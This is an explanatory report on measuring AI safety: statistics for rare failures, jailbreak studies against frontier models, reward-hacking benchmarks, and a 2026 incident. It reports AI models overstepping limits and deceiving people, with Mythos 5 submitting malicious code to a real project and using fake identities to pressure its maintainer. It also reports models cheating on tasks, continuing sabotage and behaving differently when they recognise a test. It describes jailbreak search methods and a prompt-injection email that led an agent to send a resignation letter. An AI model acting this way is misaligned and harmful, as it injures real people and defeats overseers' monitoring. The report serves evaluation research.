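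Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and designed their method to limit it. They tested it on two models: GPT-2 Small, released in 2019 with about 120 million parameters, and a model with 2.6 billion. The tests covered more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For one family of events, which depend on particular tokens appearing in the output, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling when the probability was below 1 in 10 million, even counting the computing used to build the altered model. The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error of repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about sixteenfold. Nobody has yet shown comparable accuracy for rare harmful behavior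 in a leading commercial model.

Developers can sometimes prove, rather than estimate, that a model is not safe enough. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Its method searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the ones it finds. If the grader labels the answers correctly, the total is a proven minimum for the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers the search missed could only add to it. A minimum near zero doesn't show that the model is safe, since the search may have been poor.

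### Forecasting from the worst requests

So far the request has stayed the same and only the answers have varied. After release, a model receives millions of different requests, and most of the risk may come from a few that nobody has tested. If request *i* has elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* requests once is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

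The risk of at least one failure across many requests can be high even if each request is very unlikely to fail. For example, if 100,000 independent requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 86 percent.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicts how dangerous the worst request will be in a set much larger than the test set. It extends the trend in the elicitation probabilities of the worst test requests. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Both methods rely on extreme-value theory, which shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The study assumes one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with other regularities in language models.

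The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of requests with a score above ψ. If the Gumbel assumption holds, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line among the highest scores:

ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only 1 request in *n* exceeds, set *S* = 1/*n*, so that −ln *n* = *a*ψ + *b*, and solve:

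ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

(The paper prints ln *n* − *b*, which seems to be a slip.) Reversing the conversion then gives the forecast probability, exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

The line means that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the elicitation probability of the worst request, written as a power of ten, has an exponent that shrinks in size by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the single worst has 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000 is a tenfold step, and it shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Among 10,000 requests it should shrink by another third, to about 2.7, so the worst request would elicit the behavior about once in 460 tries. Among 100,000 requests, the worst would do so about once in 60. A test with no apparent failures can therefore be used to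 predict that a larger set of requests will include one that elicits the behavior quite often.

To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to predict the worst request in much larger samples. Most of the tests used Anthropic models from 2024. For speed, the main experiments measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, which can be far lower than the probability that it would give a harmful answer of any kind.

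Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 86 percent of those from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The method underestimated the worst request 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

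An underestimate is usually more dangerous than an overestimate because it can lead a developer to release a model without a safeguard it needs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that the choice of method can depend on how much worse underestimates are. In its experiments on very small models, some methods found no failures and estimated exactly zero. Among the others, one method did best when both kinds of error were penalized equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

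The forecasts also cover misbehavior that starts with the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a company might write for a sales or medical assistant. It predicted how likely the worst of them was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. The predictions were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The questions were multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would act when it isn't limited to a list of answers.

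Angell and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, whereas the earlier study mostly estimated the probability of a single sentence. In a set of 7,725 reworded requests, estimates from 30 percent closely predicted how bad the worst of the rest would be. Neither study has checked a forecast against the billions of requests that a popular model receives.

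### Bounds on whole conversations

Many attacks take several turns, and a model that refuses a question on its own may answer it later in a conversation. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) calculate bounds for this case, using a method they call statistical certification. For each harmful goal, they collect 100 related but less harmful questions and link those on similar subjects. A program then draws conversations at random according to fixed rules. One rule picks questions without regard to the links and sometimes adds a known jailbreak. Another follows the links. A third tends to move closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

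Under each rule, the researchers drew 50 conversations per goal and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic. They used the number of failures to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate across all conversations under that rule. With no failures in 50, the interval runs from 0 to 7.1 percent. The upper limit is a little higher than the rule of three would give, because the interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end instead of 5 percent at one end.

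In the cybersecurity tests, the typical interval for DeepSeek-R1 under the first rule ran from 72 to 94 percent. For Nova Premier, an Amazon model, it ran from 0 to 7 percent. (Three of the study's authors work at Amazon.) Fifty conversations are enough to distinguish these two models but far too few to show that a model is safe. Lowering the top of the interval to 0.1 percent would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure.

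The results depend heavily on how testers draw the conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the typical interval in cybersecurity was 3 to 21 percent under the first rule and 20 to 47 percent under the adaptive one, with the same judge. Both intervals can be correct, because each describes only the conversations its own rule produces. "Certified" therefore means much less here than it does for an elevator, whose certificate covers the way people will actually use it.

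### What the bounds assume

All the upper bounds and forecasts in this section depend on assumptions about how the testers worked. The rule of three is valid only if the tests are independent, the grader is accurate, and the test inputs resemble those in real use.

Trials are easy to make independent when a computer sends the same request repeatedly, but hard otherwise. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of *m* and the results within a family have correlation ρ, *n* prompts count as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts count as about 153. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures then rises from 0.6 percent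 to roughly 2 percent.

Attempts by human attackers are even less independent, because attackers learn from each failure. Kaur argues that when an expert adapts each attempt to the last, the whole campaign counts as a single test. It would be careless to apply the rule of three to the 2,000 failed submissions to the private Fable 5 bounty as if each were a separate test, which would put the success rate below 0.15 percent. If, for example, 20 people had made those submissions, there would be about 20 tests, and the upper limit would be 14 percent. That limit would apply to the chance that one such person breaks the model in the time allowed, rather than the chance that a single submission succeeds.

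Readers can rarely make these corrections themselves. In nine public safety documents for leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. None of the documents reported how strongly the tests depended on one another.

A grader that misses failures raises the upper limit on the true failure rate proportionally. If it catches only half of them, the observed rate is half the true rate, so a clean run of *n* tests allows a true rate of about 6/*n*. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, similarly advises readers of a report of no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The problem could get worse for language models because, as Angell and colleagues point out, a sufficiently capable model might do harm in ways that the grader does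 not recognize.

The assumption that test prompts resemble real use is the hardest to meet. Kaur compared the wording of two public benchmarks with 9,089 requests people had sent to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This does not make the benchmarks bad tests of deliberate misuse, since real attacks also look unlike ordinary requests. But a benchmark run with no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless there is some reason to think the two sets of prompts are alike.

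Developers can better predict how a model will behave after release by testing it on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took conversations that users had held with its earlier models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. The simulation correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Outside evaluators usually cannot use the method because companies can seldom share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges.

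Even a perfect sample of past conversations would not cover an attacker who adapts. Suppose an attack prompt has five features, such as its tone and its stated purpose, and each feature has ten possible settings. That makes 100,000 prompts. Suppose also that exactly one of them gets past the safeguards. Testers who try 10,000 prompts, each drawn at random from the full set, have a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. If they find nothing, they can correctly report that the failure rate for random prompts is below 3 in 10,000.

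Now suppose that an attacker can tell from the model's refusals whether a change to one feature has helped. The attacker tries up to ten settings of the first feature, keeps the best one, then does the same for each remaining feature. After at most 50 attempts, the attacker has the one prompt that works and can send it repeatedly. The testers' bound still holds for random prompts, but the failure rate for this attacker is now 100 percent.

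Testers do not get such clear hints from real models, but small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They then sent Llama-3.1-8B a subset of 100 original requests, 100 times each, and 11 percent of these requests drew at least one harmful answer. When they used the rewording they estimated to be most dangerous, 61 percent did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* excludes this kind of search from its forecasts, which assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source.

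Testers can account for adaptation by treating the whole attack as the unit of testing, as Kaur proposes. A few campaigns may then provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable go up ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent. But the 90 and 10 percent are invented, and to learn the real figures a developer would have to run the same campaign against models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often have a suitable unsafe model but almost never publish how well their testers did against it. Even with those figures, the result would apply only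 to attackers with similar skill, time and access, which is one reason FAR.AI estimates what an attack costs instead of how often it succeeds.

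## What recent tests of frontier models found

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against the flagship models of four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the models and none on the other two. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the attacks, judged the answers and put a price on breaking each model.

### FAR.AI's search through public jailbreaks

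The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote most of them, because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The techniques combine in more than 100 million valid ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, without tailoring them to any particular model.

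Each combination can be used with any harmful request. The study used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half mention no wish to do harm but ask for technical details that have little or no legitimate use. The other half have an obvious harmful purpose.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

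1. They tried each combination on 8 requests and kept it if at least 4 succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They tried what was left on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that succeeded on at least 75 percent of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

A jailbreak that works on exactly 75 percent of requests has about a 97 percent chance of passing the first stage of screening, so that stage probably discarded few effective jailbreaks.

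| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Each jailbreak in the table worked in at least one domain. Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, fewer than 2 percent of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46 percent of the expert's. The prices in the last column are for random search, so they probably overstate what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

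The researchers also tested three older models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. On Grok 4.3, ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biological requests. None of them was universal for these requests on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

### How the price works

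The cost estimate is for an attacker who tries combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, tests the rest on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first combination that proves universal. The expected cost is the price of one attempt, times the average number of attempts per combination, times the number of combinations the attacker must try. If an attempt cost 10 cents, the average combination took 12 attempts, and one combination in 60 were universal, the expected cost would be $0.10 × 12 × 60, or $72.

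Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful combinations are near copies of one another, because they count ten versions of one trick as a single weakness. This is a sensible way to measure how many weaknesses a model has, but it is doubtful as a prediction of cost, since an attacker who draws at random is as likely to find one of ten copies as one of ten different tricks.

The dollar amounts also depend on how efficient the attacker is. With the eight-request screen, a universal jailbreak for one chosen domain on Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206, except in biology, where random search found none. An attacker who skipped the screen and tested every combination in full would have paid $719 to $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried, so the prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would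 spend. The prices are also for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software.

When a search finds no working combination, there is no success rate to put into the formula. The researchers therefore used the rule of three and calculated the cost as if three combinations had worked. They present the result, $14,200, as a lower limit with 95 percent confidence. The figure is the same for biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reflects how far the search went, so it cannot be used to judge which of the undefeated models is stronger.

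The limit also applies only to this pool of attacks. After 1,000 random combinations without a success, up to 3 in 1,000 of the pool could still work. In a pool of 100 million, that could mean up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker would not search for them at random. The attacks were also all fixed in advance. The study left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies because they cost too much to run on this scale, though Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI's specialists were not limited to fixed attacks in June, when they got Fable 5 to answer single harmful questions within hours.

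### Errors in the grading

An AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the answers. It scored each one for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer passed on all three. To check the grader, members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly marked 2.3 percent of the unsuccessful attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of the real successes.

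Because the grader missed some successes, the 75 percent bar is much harder to reach than it looks. If the grader's errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67 percent on average. The errors cannot be spread quite that evenly, because ten biological jailbreaks did pass on Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks on the newer models is weaker evidence than it seems.

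The grader is less likely to have missed a large weakness in the Claude and GPT models. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen answers to attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and another 100 for GPT-5.5. They first marked five of the GPT-5.5 answers as successful jailbreaks, then reversed all five in a second, blind review. Because neither sample contained a confirmed success, the researchers couldn't measure how often the grader missed successful attacks on these models, but such attacks must be rare. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers from any model were accurate or would have helped a real attacker.

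### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop every known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard omits adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm, so a model that meets it may still be insecure. A model that fails lacks defenses that other companies have already described publicly and use in their own products.

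Timm and colleagues think the stronger results came from more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic had deployed by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025. They also point out that if one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another. Where several models are about equally capable, the one with the weakest safeguards largely determines how well the public is protected.

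### From minutes to hours

AISI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how much working time it takes. According to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's jailbreaking team, the team had broken every model it had tried by December 2025. One model took about ten minutes, with an attack that was already public. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The attackers were getting better over the same period, so the increase may understate how much the defenses had improved.

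The differences within a single model were almost as large. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. Biology was also the domain where FAR.AI's random search failed on all four flagship models, which suggests companies have put the most work into safeguards there. Someone who posts a shocking answer on social media an hour after a release may therefore have found a real weakness without testing the most important safeguards. Davies reported much less progress on open-weight models, because attackers who have the parameters can remove the protections.

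Intelligence alone did not make models hard to break. In data from a contest that AISI ran with the AI security startup Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. In one such contest, held in March and April 2025, the public made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4 percent of the time (Gray Swan, 2025). Davies credits the larger improvements in robustness to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training against attacks.

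Working time is a rough measure, as Davies concedes, and it depends on who does the work. But AISI's record and FAR.AI's study both indicate that the gaps between companies are wide and that engineering can narrow them. AISI's record is also a reason not to treat FAR.AI's two clean results as proof of invulnerability, since skilled people with time to adapt had broken every earlier system they tested.

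### Cheating that nobody asked for

A model that resists every jailbreak may still misbehave while doing ordinary work. In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to score well on a task without doing it. Gray Swan thinks models often learn this in training, where passing an automatic check can earn a reward whether or not the work is done.

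The benchmark has 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1 percent of the time, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent.

Even the lowest cheating rate would add up over many tasks. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had a 0.8 percent probability of cheating at each opportunity, and the opportunities were independent, it would have a 55 percent probability of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1 percent, that probability would be over 98 percent.

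These calculations assume that a model is equally likely to cheat at every opportunity, which cannot be established from 25 scenarios. An overall rate of 0.8 percent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats 20 percent of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user's risk would depend almost entirely on whether their work resembled that one scenario.

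A developer's results can also vary a lot from one kind of failure to another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the tracker's prompt-injection benchmark. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the bottom of another list, but it is a different model, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model's results vary this much.

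Cheating rates were higher on a second benchmark, CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built to detect shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives a rate of 11 percent for Opus 5.5, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure for the same model. Opus 5.5 still had the lowest rate, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. Any OpenAI models tested therefore did no better than 39 percent, although OpenAI took the top four places on Gray Swan's list. On both benchmarks, some models cheated far more than others, and Grok and Gemini models did badly. A Center for AI Safety researcher said that plain instructions, such as telling the model to do its own work, can sometimes reduce cheating, so the rates depend partly on the testers' prompts.

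AISI found that AI models cheated in its hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol taking forbidden actions after raising concerns about them in its reasoning. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat. It used an AI monitor to search their reasoning and actions for anything outside the permitted scope, and it treats the measured cheating rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

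AISI also tested whether models would carry on with sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 never did, though this does not prove that its true rate is zero. The two newest models tested, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, had the best and worst results, respectively.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the real software project

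AISI found the most serious misbehavior in July 2026, while measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

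In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. This and related activity went on from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that nobody should run such tests without monitoring them.

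Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages telling others on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs that were set up correctly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary before.

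The 21 percent rate shows that Mythos 5 was capable of sustained deception that nobody had requested, but it can't be used to estimate how often the model would do this for a customer. Fable 5, the public model, has the same parameters and may have a similar tendency, though its classifiers should block much of the hacking.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of why the incident had happened. AISI (2026) examined how far a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to a certain point, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing the attack would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make it clear that the target was a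 real person with no connection to the test.

The edits did not make the model attack less often. When asked, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful, but it still attacked when allowed to continue. In its written reasoning, it tended to justify this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the errors all favored continuing, whereas random confusion would have produced errors in both directions.

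Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The test setup alone can't explain such a large difference, since all the models faced similar conditions. But AISI tried a range of similar scenarios and found the same kind of behavior in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic.

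The false justifications may also make such behavior harder to catch. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the attack immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors probably would not have, because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate. AISI, whose study covered only cybersecurity tests, warned that written reasoning alone cannot establish what caused a model's actions.

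### When a model recognizes a test

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these studies. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. Better training should carry over to real use, but good behavior that depends on recognizing a test would not.

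If a model can recognize tests, its measured rate of misbehavior can be far below its rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of the test runs, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. If its successor misbehaves under the same conditions and at the same rate but recognizes 90 percent, they will measure 0.5 percent, and the new model will look twice as safe even though both misbehave 5 percent of the time in real use.

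Running more tests does not solve the problem of models recognizing tests, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under testing, which may differ from the rate in real use. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three would normally put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1 percent. If the model recognized 90 percent of those runs as tests, only the other 300 are evidence about its behavior in real use, and the limit is 1 percent. Testers usually do not know which 300 those are, and reading the transcripts will not always identify them, since Mythos 5 sometimes recognized tests without saying so.

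A model can also behave worse when it believes a task is only a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The model is supposed to attack the target in such an exercise, so if it wrongly believes everything around it is simulated, it can cause damage while following its instructions.

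Mythos 5's conduct in July has no such innocent explanation. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model at one point concluded in its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was probably real, but it then treated the developers there as part of the exercise. In AISI's later experiments, clear statements that the target was real had no effect, so it is doubtful that a correct belief would have stopped the attack.

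A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is less of a problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of the model's own misbehavior. A tester's jailbreak prompt can be identical to a criminal's, so a model that refuses it because it looks like a test will also refuse the criminal. In tests of misbehavior, the clues are in the artificial setting, such as an invented company or a conveniently unguarded password, and real work lacks those clues.

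Testers can try to remove those clues. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, run in simulated settings that the models could not reliably tell apart from real use. The tests found no confirmed sabotage. A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less in such settings, since it would presumably have the same suspicion in real use and behave the same way. However, the tests cover only the scenarios that the testers thought to build, and Souly still lists recognition of tests as a limitation. Testers would also have to check whether each new model can tell the simulation from real use, because it may notice differences that its predecessor missed.

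## Why developers expect some failures to remain

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider", and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. On June 30, it made the stronger claim that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. A fully robust model built next year would contradict the June 30 claim but not the June 12 one, which was only about current technology.

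OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post about a web browser with a built-in AI agent, calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams that target people. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made a similar forecast that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. NIST, the US standards institute, went further. Announcing a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev, it said there will always be a prompt that gets an AI system to "disregard its rules".

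AI companies have an interest in this view, because it would be unfair to blame them for a jailbreak if nobody can prevent every one. But the NCSC and NIST, which don't sell models, reach much the same conclusion, so self-interest can't fully explain why people hold it. The practical reasons support the view more strongly than the mathematical proofs do.

### Refusals learned from examples

Developers teach a language model what to refuse by training it on examples until it handles most of them correctly, because nobody writes a complete rule. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), a brief from a US policy group, compares this to a program that learns to tell cats from dogs by their ears and pupils. The program draws a boundary between the animals it has seen, and it can misclassify an odd-looking cat. A language model's refusals depend on the same kind of boundary in a far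 larger space. Training examples cover a tiny share of the possible prompts, and attackers look for prompts the examples missed.

Image recognition has had this problem for longer. Researchers found that a few specially designed stickers on a stop sign could keep a self-driving car's vision system from recognizing it, although people could still read the sign. Retraining a system on such images helps, but ARI argues that no dataset can include every manipulation and that a model has limited room to store the corrections. It quotes Nicholas Carlini, an expert on these attacks who works at Anthropic, as saying that the field produced "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

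That is a little harsh on certified robustness, a branch of the field that proves that no change below a certain size can alter a system's answer. One method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, the label cannot change unless someone alters the image by more than

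*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and 84 percent of the votes, *R* is about 0.5. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used this method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their system classified 49 percent of the test images correctly with a guarantee against any change smaller than 0.5. Spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. So the guarantee was real, but it covered only invisible changes, and only half of the images.

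Such a guarantee is hard even to state for language. Adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A jailbreaker also doesn't need to stay close to any original prompt.

Training also tends to make bad behavior rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, rarity is not enough. They describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

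P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt shifts the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever part was likelier to have written it. Suppose the bad part starts with a weight of 2 in a billion, and each sentence in the attacker's prompt is 20,000 times likelier to come from the bad part than from the good one. After one sentence, the odds of bad behavior are 4 in 100,000. After two they are nearly even, and after three they are 16,000 to 1. In general, a prompt of

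(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences is enough, where β is the average logarithm of the factor per sentence (9.9 in this example) and ε is how far the model may still be from behaving as badly as the bad part. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, better training buys little. If the developer made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need less than one additional sentence.

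The numbers in this example are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. In their experiment, Llama 2, a model from 2023, lost its trained behavior after about three sentences. They used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for the bad part, and they tested traits such as disagreeableness, not help with weapons.

The theorem assumes that the model contains a distinct bad part that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains easy to distinguish from the good part however long the prompt gets. A nonzero chance of harm doesn't establish this, since every ordinary language model gives every possible text some probability. The theorem also covers only the model itself. If the developer samples 100 answers and shows the user the best one, the attacker in the example needs only about half a sentence more, because the system always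 returns one of the 100. But the theorem doesn't cover a classifier that can return nothing, or an account ban after the tenth suspicious attempt. Wolf and colleagues themselves point out that a limit on prompt length could protect a well-trained model.

### Commands and content in one stream

Databases once had a problem much like prompt injection. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. As David C recounts, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, largely because developers adopted queries that fix the command in advance. The database then treats anything typed into the form only as content.

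A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark outside material as data and train the model to ignore commands inside it. But the marks are also tokens, and the model learns to follow them from examples, which leaves the same gaps as before. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can keep rewording a command.

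Failures have more serious consequences when an agent is allowed to do more. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent, and one attack it found was an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

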